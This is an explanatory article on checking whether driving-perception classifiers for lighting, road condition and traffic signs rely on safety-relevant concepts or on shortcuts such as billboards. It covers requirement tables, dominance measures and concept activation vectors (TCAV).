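# Checking that driving-perception classifiers rely on safety-relevant concepts

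## What the check asks, and why test accuracy does not answer it

A driving-perception classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a camera image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "night" or "wet road". Developers mostly judge these programs by accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly. But a classifier can give the right label based on something irrelevant to that label. Accuracy does not show which parts of the image produced the label, so a separate check is needed to find out.

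In a constructed example, a company trains a classifier to tell day from night on footage from city centres. Nearly every street in that footage has a lit billboard in view after dark, and hardly any does by day. The classifier scores 98% on images the company set aside for testing, so engineers let its output choose the camera and headlight settings. Then a car drives down an unlit country road at 11 p.m., under a black sky with no billboards in sight, and the classifier returns "day". Training had tied the label "night" to bright rectangles, which works very well on the company's own images.

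### Three classifiers and their data

The lighting classifier takes a whole camera frame and returns day, dusk or night. Its usual dataset is BDD100K (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which has 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each that drivers uploaded from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. One frame from each video is tagged for weather (six types), scene (six types) and time of day (three types). The dataset has about equal numbers of day and night videos. Yu and colleagues' network averaged only 50 to 60% accuracy on the weather and scene tags. That result is now dated, but the tags are still in use. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) has a video model predict them to measure how much of the scene the model captures.

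A vehicle can use the lighting label because its other perception functions get worse in the dark. When Yu and colleagues trained an object detector on 30,000 daytime images, it reached an average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) builds a monitor that uses weather, scene, time of day, and measures such as brightness and blur to learn when a detector is likely to err. The study took the time of day from BDD100K's tags, but on the road a classifier would have to supply it, and a false "day" would feed into the estimate of how far to trust the detector.

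The road-condition classifier returns dry, wet or snow, conditions that affect braking distance and cornering speed. BDD100K is less useful here because none of its image tags describes the road surface, and rainy weather is an unreliable sign of a wet road because asphalt stays wet after the rain stops. Researchers therefore collect their own images. *Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification* (2025) uses a phone camera on the roads around a Karlsruhe campus and reports over 95% accuracy, but it classifies types of surface (asphalt, gravel and paving, some of it damaged), not wetness. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) is closer to the task. It uses about 22,000 hand-labelled images from New York State's roadside cameras, in six classes that include dry, wet, snow and severe snow. Those cameras are stationary,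 so the results do not apply to a camera on a moving car.

A traffic-sign classifier receives a crop of the camera image, but the crop can include some of the sign's surroundings. In the in-vehicle design of *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a detector finds the sign and passes only that region to the classifier, which returns a probability for each of 41 sign types. A last stage then takes a vote across successive frames to keep the label from flickering. The designers enlarge the region to include some of the background and the mounting because, they argue, this context helps to tell signs apart.

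The standard dataset for traffic signs is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which dates from a 2011 competition and contains real photographs in 43 classes. It leaves little room to measure further improvement. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) report 99.9% accuracy for a current network that they trained and tested on GTSRB. The same network scored between 87 and 89% on their own computer-rendered images of the same 43 signs, and 77% on CATERED, another synthetic set. Some of the drop on CATERED must come from the test images themselves, since even a network trained on CATERED reaches only 86% on it. Still, the network's accuracy on GTSRB was a poor guide to its accuracy on the other two sets.

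### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 of them. In a convolutional network, the common type for images, the first layer moves small sets of weights across the grid. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products and typically replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that image. Each later layer does similar arithmetic on the activations of the layer before it. According to Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, early layers detect edges and textures, and deeper layers detect object parts and eventually whole objects.

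The last layer outputs one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z<sub>k</sub> is the score of class k, the probability of class k is exp(z<sub>k</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(z<sub>j</sub>) over all classes j. Scores of 0.5 for day, 1 for dusk and 3 for night give about 7%, 11% and 82%, so the classifier returns "night".

Training sets the network's weights using the probability p that the network gives to the correct label for each training image. It computes the loss −ln p (about 0.20 for p = 0.82) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. Because the loss is computed only from p, it doesn't measure which part of the image the network used as evidence.

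People can describe that evidence in terms of concepts, which are properties or objects that a person can name in an image, such as wet asphalt, a red border or a billboard. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that concepts can be objects, parts of objects or properties of a whole scene ("sunny"), and that they need not be among the labels the network outputs. For example, a lighting classifier has no output for billboards, but its activations may well carry information about them, usually spread over many numbers.

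A classifier's safety-relevant concepts are those that ought to decide its answer, and its written requirement has to specify them. Incidental concepts, such as advertising, may appear in the scene but should not change the answer. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues instead use the word for the decision rule built on such a cue. A shortcut need not be a concept. Geirhos and colleagues mention fine-grained image patterns, almost invisible to people, that networks use effectively, and a check that works through a list of named concepts will miss those.

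### Why a held-out test can miss the shortcut

The usual test is to train a network on a random part of the collected images and measure its accuracy on the rest. This shows whether the network has merely memorised its training images, but not whether it relies on a cue found throughout the collection, because the random split puts that cue in both the training and test images.

Suppose, again as a constructed case, that the company's test set has 1,000 city images:

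| | Label: night | Label: day |
|---|---|---|
| Lit billboard in view | 490 | 10 |
| No lit billboard | 10 | 490 |

A classifier that answers "night" exactly when it detects a lit billboard gets 490 + 490 = 980 of the 1,000 test images right. Another classifier relies on the sky and the light on the road, and makes 20 mistakes scattered at random. Both have a test accuracy of 98%.

Let n be the share of night images in a test set, a the share of night images with a lit billboard, and b the share of day images with one. The billboard classifier's accuracy is then n·a + (1 − n)·(1 − b). In the city, this is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.98. On country roads without advertising, a and b are both zero, so the classifier gets every night image wrong and its accuracy falls to 1 − n. Collecting 100,000 more city images would only make the 98% estimate more precise.

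Only the 20 images, out of 1,000, in which billboard and label disagree can distinguish the two classifiers. On those, the billboard classifier gets none right, and the other should get 19 or 20. One remedy is therefore to report accuracy separately for each combination of billboard and label instead of as one average. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes the general point that a high average can hide unacceptable results for particular subgroups. But this remedy works only if someone thought to record billboards and the collection includes images in which billboard and label disagree.

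In a small experiment of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and the ordinary test could not show which one the network had learned.

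The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and base its prediction largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A classifier trained on images from fixed roadside cameras could learn a similar shortcut, because each camera's background is constant and some sites get far more snow than others. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* rules out this shortcut by testing on cameras that contributed no training images, and reports 81.5% accuracy. That figure deserves more weight than a higher one from a random split would, but the test would not detect reliance on a cue common to all the cameras.

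Real networks rarely rely on a single cue as the billboard classifier does, which makes the problem harder to see. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered synthetic images of 82 German sign types in two versions. One placed each sign where the traffic code makes it likely, such as wildlife warnings in the countryside and warnings of children in town. The other shuffled the backgrounds at random. A network trained on frontal views with matched backgrounds scored 99.89% on matched test images and 99.80% on shuffled ones, while a network trained with shuffled backgrounds scored 99.88% and 99.83%. A standard estimate of how much each image patch contributed placed 66% of the positive evidence on the sign itself after shuffled training and 63% after matched training. The networks' dependence on the background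 differed measurably, but their accuracy on the same kind of test images differed by at most 0.03 percentage points.

This is fairly good news for sign recognition, since a clean frontal sign contains nearly everything needed to classify it. However, the test images had no fog, snow or heavy occlusion, which are the conditions where the surroundings would help a network most.

Higher accuracy also does not reliably show that a classifier avoids shortcuts. *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of everyday object recognition, found that networks can classify images fairly well from the background alone. More accurate networks tended to make more use of backgrounds, but they were also more robust to background changes.

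### What the label specifies and what the network learns

A developer who labels an image "night" means roughly that the sky is dark and the scene depends on artificial light. The network receives only the pixels and the label, for many thousands of images, and can learn any rule that predicts the label from the pixels. In the star-and-moon case, Geirhos and colleagues write, the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". More data of the same sort does not solve this, because it contains the same systematic biases.

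D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways a model can learn a rule other than the intended one. In a structural failure, the predictor that scores best on the data relies on an unintended cue. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink may have carried information that was not otherwise in the image, in which case the best-scoring predictor had to use it. In an underspecified training pipeline, several rules score equally well and nothing in the training favours the intended one. To show that this is common, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. The networks scored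 equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. This happened in every application they tried, including computer vision and medical imaging.

The two classifiers in the table above tie at 980, so that company's pipeline is underspecified. If a third classifier could reach 995 by combining billboards with the sky, the failure would be structural, and training would favour the classifier that uses billboards. A structural failure requires different data or a constraint on the network, because retraining on the same images will bring the cue back. With underspecification, training can produce a good classifier without losing accuracy, but the next run may not produce one. A check on one trained network therefore does not cover its successor, even if the code and the data are identical.

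Networks also seem to rely more on features that are simple to compute. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) links shortcuts to this bias and adds that classes with few training images are especially prone to them. In a lighting classifier, dusk would probably be such a class.

Not every correlation is a fault. Wildlife warning signs do stand in the countryside, and Sielemann and colleagues call it "debatable" whether such correlations are spurious or legitimate. They also found that networks relied more on the area outside the sign when they had to handle signs of several shapes, presumably because a sign's outline is visible only against its background. Someone has to decide what information each classifier may use before any measurement can count as evidence of a fault.

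### Three questions to keep apart

Test accuracy measures how often a classifier is right in conditions like those of the test set. The check tests whether the safety-relevant concepts together influence the classifier's answer more than the incidental ones do, by a stated measure and margin. A classifier can do well on either one and badly on the other. The billboard classifier is right in the city, but for a bad reason. A classifier that relies only on sky and road light may wrongly return "night" under a black thundercloud at noon, even though it used the proper evidence.

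A vehicle's safety depends on much more than its classifier. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the usual chain from sensors to perception, planning and control. In its analysis, a network that nobody can explain is not directly hazardous, but its failure modes can stay hidden until the vehicle is in operation. How much a failure matters depends on the later stages of the chain. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts two errors that its networks often made. Reading a limit of 20 as 70 could send the car well over a safe speed, whereas mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing still leaves it with a warning. Voting over successive frames can absorb either error if it is isolated. It offers little protection against a shortcut such as relying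 on billboards, because on a road without billboards the cue is missing from successive frames too.

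## Deciding which concepts each classifier should rely on

Engineers need to write down which concepts should influence a classifier before they measure which ones do. If they measure first, they can too easily decide that whatever the network uses is acceptable. For example, they could interpret a strong influence from headlights as either a fault or reasonable behavior.

Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) had difficulty specifying perception requirements in advance. They often relied instead on example scenarios and on the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic for which a developer designs a driving system. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) starts from hazard analysis. Engineers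 go through the situations that the ODD allows and ask what crash could follow if the system perceived each one wrongly. From this they work out which facts the system has to perceive and how much uncertainty they can accept. For example, a big pothole affects safety, while minor roughness in the road surface affects only comfort.

For the lighting classifier, a first version of the requirement might read:

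> On every road in the ODD, the choice between day, dusk and night shall depend mainly on the brightness of the sky and on shadows. Street lamps and headlights may contribute to it. Billboards and shop fronts shall not change it.

The word "mainly" still needs a definition, and so do the labels.

### What the labels and concepts mean

"Night" has at least two reasonable definitions. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from the British standards body BSI, defines day as more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, night as less than 1 lux, and anything between as a "low-ambient" condition. The other definition uses the height of the sun. Fotios and Robbins (2022), in *Incorrect categorisation of ambient light level*, list three stages of twilight: civil (the sun is up to 6 degrees below the horizon), nautical (6 to 12 degrees) and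 astronomical (12 to 18 degrees). In clear weather, civil twilight gives enough daylight for outdoor activity without road lighting, whereas in astronomical twilight the sky looks fully dark. A developer might therefore define "dusk" as the first two stages.

Whether "day" is defined by the sun's height or by ambient light affects which concepts are relevant. If the sun's height defines it, the correct answer under a black thundercloud at noon is still "day". If ambient light defines it, a dark enough cloud makes the scene low-ambient, and a classifier that relies on the sky is right to stop answering "day" (though "night" would still be wrong). Ambient light seems the better definition if the vehicle uses the label to set its camera and headlights, because the camera has to work in that light. But a lit city street at midnight may well exceed 1 lux, so the requirement also has to state whether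 lamplight counts.

Each concept also needs a definition, which words alone cannot fully provide. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this grounding problem. A formal rule can define a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs, but then someone has to define a leg in terms of pixels, and nobody can do that completely. Defining wet asphalt as "asphalt with a sheen" has the same problem. The requirement therefore needs example images alongside the words, including borderline ones such as a damp road with dry wheel tracks. Czarnecki and Salay suggest finding weak definitions by measuring how often human labellers disagree.

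### The same concept in three tasks

Whether a concept is relevant depends on the task. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, apply this to objects on a highway. Nobody had specified what perception must provide there, so they started from what physics and traffic law require of the car's movements. They assumed the worst about everything uncertain and counted an object as relevant if it could change the set of paths open to the car. A relevant truck can therefore become irrelevant within a few seconds.

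Lighting should decide a lighting classifier's answer, but a stop-sign classifier should give the same answer at noon, at dusk and under a street lamp. The table shows one defensible way to mark which concepts each of the three classifiers should rely on.

| Concept | Lighting (day, dusk, night) | Road condition (dry, wet, snow) | Traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky brightness | Required: the sky is the main source of ambient light | Forbidden: asphalt can be wet under a clear sky | Forbidden: a sign means the same at any hour |
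| Shadows | Required: they show whether the sun or a lamp lights the scene | Forbidden: a shadow on dry asphalt can resemble a wet patch | Forbidden: a branch's shadow does not change the sign |
| Street lamps | Permitted: they come on as daylight fades, but many roads have none | Forbidden: they light wet and dry roads alike | Forbidden: they stand beside signs of every type |
| Headlights | Permitted: common at night, but many cars use them by day | Forbidden: drivers also need them on dry nights | Forbidden: glare does not change the sign's type |
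| Surface reflection | Forbidden: a wet road shines by day and by night | Required: a film of water makes asphalt shine | Forbidden: it belongs to the road, not the sign |
| Lane markings | Forbidden: the paint is the same day and night | Permitted: snow hides them, but so does wear | Forbidden: the sign is complete without them |
| Sign shape | Forbidden: it does not vary with the light | Forbidden: it does not vary with the weather | Required: an octagon means "stop" |
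| Sign symbol | Forbidden: it does not vary with the light | Forbidden: a slippery-road sign may stand beside a dry road | Required: limits of 20 and 70 differ only in their digits |
| Billboard | Forbidden: its brightness is up to the advertiser | Forbidden: it may show a snowy scene | Forbidden: it may show a picture of a sign |
| Shop front | Forbidden: shops may light their windows at any hour | Forbidden: it has no bearing on the road surface | Forbidden: a logo can resemble a sign |

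A classifier's required concepts are its safety-relevant concepts, and its forbidden concepts are its incidental ones. Permitted concepts, which belong to neither group, may contribute to the classifier's answer, and engineers measure and report them separately.

Light affects how well a system recognises signs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports tests of stop-sign perception, including some with altered signs or severe sun glare, and finds that even small changes in the sun's altitude can strongly affect the system. Some effect is unavoidable because a dark image contains less information about the sign. A sensible requirement allows poor light to lower the classifier's confidence, but not to make it classify a stop sign as a different sign.

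Some of the marks are debatable. For example, lit street lamps are permitted and lit billboards are forbidden, although both give off artificial light and are more common in night images. The argument for permitting street lamps is that cities install them to light the road and switch them on when daylight fades. BSI also gives street lights and oncoming vehicle lights as its examples of artificial illumination. A billboard may be bright at any hour and can show any picture. A developer who disagrees with a mark can change it, but should do so before the measurement and record the reason.

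### Cues that are true but indirect

An open umbrella usually means rain, and headlights often mean poor light. Research on image classification tends to sort such cues by whether they belong to the object. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts a visual feature as core if it is always part of the object's definition, as limbs are for a dog, and as spurious if it is only likely to appear with the object. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) makes nearly the same distinction. This distinction works better for road signs, which have parts, than for "night" or "wet", which are states of a whole scene. *Salient ImageNet* also acknowledges that even its more formal definition is incomplete.

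Forbidding every indirect cue could also do harm. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) compared how strongly core and spurious features responded in misclassified images. In 84 classes, the spurious features seemed to cause the errors. In other classes, the core features responded too strongly to the wrong images, and the spurious features corrected the mistake. The paper therefore warns that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences, and recommends looking at each class.

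The "permitted" mark can handle such cues if the requirement limits how the classifier uses them. A permitted concept should not outweigh required ones that are clearly visible, so the classifier should still answer "day" when it sees headlights under a bright sky. The absence of a permitted concept also should not count as evidence. An empty road is no reason to answer "day", even though oncoming headlights are some reason to answer "night". The billboard classifier made this kind of mistake on the country road.

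Umbrellas are a poor cue for classifying the road surface. People open them because it is raining, not because the road is wet, and some people use them for shade. A classifier that detects current rainfall could reasonably rely on them.

### Concepts that occur together

The octagon and the word STOP nearly always appear together. Both are required, so engineers can usually treat them as one concept and ignore how much the classifier relies on each. The exception is an operational design domain (ODD) with heavy snowfall, where snow may cover one, so the classifier may have to rely on the other alone.

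Required and forbidden concepts that appear together are a bigger problem, as with dark skies and lit billboards in the company's city footage. The requirement should name such pairs so that engineers know to collect or edit images in which only one appears. Snow on the road and snow on the verge are another pair. After a plough has passed, the road may be only wet while the verge is white, and a classifier that relied on the verge would still return "snow".

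Advertising that depicts a road sign is an even harder case. Suppose a driving school's billboard shows a large photograph of a stop sign, and the detector passes that part of the image to the sign classifier. The octagon and the word STOP are required concepts, so a classifier that follows the table outputs "stop". But both are part of a billboard, which is a forbidden concept. The table's marks can't resolve this conflict, because the right answer depends on whether the label means that the image shows a stop sign or that a stop sign applies to this car.

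Under the first reading, the classifier is right, and another component has to determine whether the sign is real, perhaps from its position or a map. Under the second, the classifier needs an extra output for "not a valid sign", and the sign's mounting, which the crop in *Beyond Benchmarks* already includes, becomes a required concept. Either arrangement could work, as long as the requirement specifies which component checks that the sign is valid.

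### Where the list comes from

Developers can take much of the list of concepts from existing operational design domain (ODD) taxonomies. BSI's taxonomy has three top-level categories: scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Its road-surface conditions include ice, snow, standing water, wet road, and contamination by leaves, oil or mud. It lists the sun's height and position, cloud, and artificial light under illumination. Its fixed road structures are buildings, street lights, street furniture and vegetation. The taxonomy does not list advertising, but users may add their own attributes.

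That specification informed ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503. BSI withdrew its version in March 2025 and published *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) to help developers apply the international one. That April, ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for automotive testing and simulation, released OpenODD 1.0.0, which specifies how to write an ODD in machine-readable formats.

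These taxonomies describe driving conditions rather than visual evidence. "Wet road" is an entry in BSI's list, but it is also the label that the classifier has to produce. The developer still has to identify the visual signs of a wet road, such as a sheen, reflected lamps, or spray behind the car in front. To find incidental concepts, the developer also has to consider what else will be in the picture. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that BSI and ISO provide taxonomies of the operational domain, the whole set of attributes that conditions can have, and that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer. This distinction helps with incidental concepts because a developer can exclude snow from the ODD and not drive the car when it snows, but billboards will be beside the road whether or not anyone lists them.

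A list of concepts also needs a default for anything it omits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD offers two defaults for ODDs. In restrictive mode, anything unspecified is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode, it is inside. For concepts, the cautious default is to forbid anything unlisted. If engineers later discover that a lighting classifier relies on petrol-station canopies, that is then already a fault under the existing requirement.

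Traffic law is another source of concepts. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) extracts each duty that applies to a car from the German road traffic regulations, along with the objects involved. For instance, the rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing gives the car a duty towards pedestrians and also requires it to perceive the carriageway. The paper then merges objects that carry identical duties, so trees and walls can share a category even though they look different. This leaves 39 legal categories, including one for "no regulation". They only partly match the categories in common driving datasets, and another country's law might produce different ones.

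This method shows which things a vehicle must tell apart, but it usually doesn't show what evidence the vehicle should use. Road signs are an exception, because the law prescribes their appearance. Mori and colleagues left out individual sign types, noting that there may be 313 or more, depending on the countries included. An engineer can fill that gap by noting from the official catalogue how each sign differs from the others. German speed-limit signs for 20 and 70 share a red-bordered circle, so the classifier must be required to use the number. Only the stop sign is octagonal, so a classifier can identify it by shape without using the word.

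Experienced drivers can also suggest concepts. For the dataset *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had annotators with driving experience mark and rank up to five elements per frame that they would prioritise in the same situation. A second annotator checked each sample. The elements fall into four categories (vehicles, vulnerable road users, obstacles and traffic controls), which are divided into 19 types. But elements that matter to a driving decision may not matter to a classifier's task. For example, a cyclist may rank first for the driver but be an incidental concept for a lighting classifier.

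### What a missing concept costs

No list of concepts will be complete. ISO acknowledges that, in practice, a definition of the operational design domain (ODD) will not cover everything a vehicle may meet. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) shows how leaving out a property can hide a systematic failure. In its baseline test, a pedestrian detector was unreliable for both adults and children, and its results varied from run to run. A further experiment varied only the pedestrian's size. In 50% fog, the detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. If size had not been on the list of properties to vary, the tests might have shown only that the detector was inconsistent.

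In a dominance check, omitting an incidental concept makes a classifier look better than it is, and omitting a safety-relevant one makes it look worse. Suppose that sky and shadows together have an influence of 0.30 on a lighting classifier's answers, billboards have 0.10, and lit petrol-station canopies, which nobody listed, have 0.45. The safety-relevant concepts appear to outweigh the incidental ones by 0.30 to 0.10, but the incidental ones actually outweigh them by 0.55 to 0.30. The requirement table above omits a safety-relevant concept, because it has no row for a sign's colour. The check would therefore not count a classifier's reliance on the red border, even though the classifier should rely on it. An engineer who wanted to build a classifier from colour, shape and symbol would have to add that row first.

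One partial remedy is to add an entry for every part of the image that no listed concept covers and count it as incidental. The canopies would then show up as a large unexplained influence. This does not help with cues that have no location of their own, such as a fine pattern across the whole frame. Czarnecki and Salay add that some relevant situations cannot be constructed from existing knowledge, so developers need extensive testing and data collection in the field to discover them.

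### Three definitions of dominance

To define "mainly", engineers first need a number for the influence of one concept on the answer for one image. *C-DFF* (2026), a diagnostic method for testing driving perception in simulation, provides one. It divides the image into a grid and assigns cells to concepts. Each cell has a "decisive mass", which is its part in the evidence needed to change the system's output. For concept k in image x, let A<sub>k</sub>(x) be the number of cells that belong to the concept and B<sub>k</sub>(x) their total decisive mass. The concept's importance is then

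c<sub>k</sub>(x) = B<sub>k</sub>(x) / max(1, A<sub>k</sub>(x)),

which is the average mass per cell, or zero if the concept is absent.

Dividing by area can change which concept ranks higher. If the sky covers 60 cells with a total mass of 12, its importance is 0.2. A billboard that covers 4 cells with a total mass of 2 has an importance of 0.5, so it ranks higher even though the sky has six times its total mass. The total seems closer to what "mainly" means, while the average is better at exposing a small object with a strong effect. With the average, splitting a concept can also double its weight. If an engineer lists the billboard's frame and picture separately and each averages 0.5, they add up to 1.0. The requirement therefore has to specify both the measure and the list of concepts.

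With those fixed, let R(x) be the summed influence of the safety-relevant concepts on image x, N(x) the summed influence of the incidental ones, and D(x) = R(x) − N(x). For a test set of n images and a margin m, dominance can mean any of the following:

- On average, the safety-relevant group has more influence: (D(x<sub>1</sub>) + … + D(x<sub>n</sub>)) / n > m.
- The safety-relevant group wins on a large enough share q of the images: (number of images with D(x) > m) / n ≥ q.
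- The safety-relevant group wins on every image, even the worst: min D(x<sub>i</sub>) > m, where the minimum is over all n images.

Here are made-up values of D for two classifiers on the same five images. On the first image, classifier A has R = 0.90 and N = 0.10.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| Image 2 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| Image 3 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Image 4 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
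| Image 5 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Average | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Share of images won | 40% | 80% |
| Worst image | −0.10 | −0.90 |

With m = 0 and q = 75%, classifier A passes the average test because two very good images offset three slightly bad ones, but those three make it fail the share test. Classifier B has the opposite results. Both fail the worst-case test. A classifier that passes the worst-case test always passes the other two at the same margin, but passing one of those two doesn't guarantee passing the other.

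The worst case is closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but one mislabelled image can fail a good classifier. Adding images can also lower the minimum but never raise it, so a classifier tends to score better on a small test set. The share avoids both problems but treats a loss of 0.01 the same as a loss of 0.90. A useful compromise is to compute the average separately for each condition in the ODD, such as unlit country roads at night, and require every average to exceed m, so that good results on city images cannot offset a failure on country roads.

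All of these definitions also depend on which images engineers include. If an image contains no incidental concept, N(x) is zero under the *C-DFF* formula, and with m = 0 the safety-relevant group dominates if it has any influence. In a test set where 900 of 1,000 images are like this, a classifier could score 90% on the share even if incidental concepts dominated in the other 100. It is therefore better to compute dominance over images that contain both groups, and to report how many there are. Even then, the formula gives an absent concept no influence, so it misses cases like the unlit country road, where the absence of a billboard led the classifier to answer "day".

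## Measuring a concept's influence inside the network

Engineers can also use the network's activations to measure the influence of a concept that is absent from an image. If a direction in the activations corresponds to the presence of a billboard, they can calculate how a small step in that direction would change the "night" score, even for an image of a country road with no billboard.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the best-known method of this kind. TCAV works on a trained classifier without retraining it, and the images that define a concept can come from outside the training data.

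### From example images to a score

To learn how "wet surface" influences the "wet" output of a road-condition classifier, an engineer first collects images that show the concept and comparison images that don't. A few dozen can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that arms mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried.

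The engineer runs both sets of images through the network and records the activations at one layer, l. If the layer has m activations, each image x becomes a point f<sub>l</sub>(x) in m-dimensional space. A linear separator is a flat boundary that divides the concept images from the comparison images as well as possible. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points towards the concept images.

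Now let h<sub>k</sub>(a) be the score for class k, before softmax, that the rest of the network computes from activations a. The sensitivity of class k to the concept in image x is the derivative of that score along v:

S(x) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [h<sub>k</sub>(f<sub>l</sub>(x) + εv) − h<sub>k</sub>(f<sub>l</sub>(x))] / ε = ∇h<sub>k</sub>(f<sub>l</sub>(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h<sub>k</sub> lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If a layer has only two activations, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a step of 0.1 along the CAV raises the score by about 0.028.

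The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this derivative is positive. If X<sub>k</sub> is the set of images with label k,

TCAV score = (number of images x in X<sub>k</sub> with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in X<sub>k</sub>).

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both are random, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues retrain the separator many times, typically 500, using a different batch of random images each time. They apply a t-test to the scores and accept the concept only if the average differs significantly from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In their tests on zebras, this step removed vectors for "dotted" that had produced high scores. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the baseline from vectors trained only on random images. That seems safer, because random directions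 need not average exactly 0.5 in a given layer.

A score can be statistically significant but weak. If 500 runs average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, and t is about 3.4. That result is clearly significant, but the concept raises the output in barely more than half of the images. The reruns also vary only the random images, so they don't show how the score would change if someone else had picked the pictures of wet roads.

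### The taxi and cucumber experiment

To check TCAV, Kim and colleagues needed to already know what evidence the networks used. They made a training set of pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each captioned at the bottom, and trained four networks on versions with different amounts of caption noise. Without noise, every picture of a taxi contained the word "cab". At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify these images by the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they removed the captions and measured accuracy again. A network that had relied on captions should do badly without them.

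On taxis, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each case. On cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate when tested without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the picture. Heat maps of important pixels were much less useful. Using such maps for two of the networks, 50 online workers identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

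This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a shortcut as blatant as a written label. However, the experiment dates from 2017 and used three classes and two concepts, either of which could decide the answer on its own. It doesn't show that TCAV would find a billboard that contributes a tenth of the evidence, or that it would rank ten concepts correctly.

A medical test in the same paper is closer to what a developer would do. The network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The score helped identify a possible cause of an error already visible in the accuracy figures, which is easier than certifying that no such cause exists.

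### How often and how much

A dominance claim is about how much each concept influences the answer, but the TCAV score measures only how often a concept shifts the answer in one direction. The following invented numbers describe the "wet" output of a road-condition classifier on 200 images of wet roads, with derivatives per unit step along each CAV.

| | Billboard | Wet surface |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a positive derivative | 190, at +0.02 each | 150, at +0.80 each |
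| Images with a negative derivative | 10, at −0.02 each | 50, at −0.10 each |
| TCAV score | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average derivative | 0.018 | 0.575 |
| Distance between images with and without the concept | 10 | 2 |
| Average derivative × distance | 0.18 | 1.15 |

The TCAV score ranks the billboard first, although its average derivative is about 32 times smaller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score uses only the derivative's sign and that another measure could use its size. Brown and Kvinge do this in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* by averaging S(x) over the images that the network assigns to the class.

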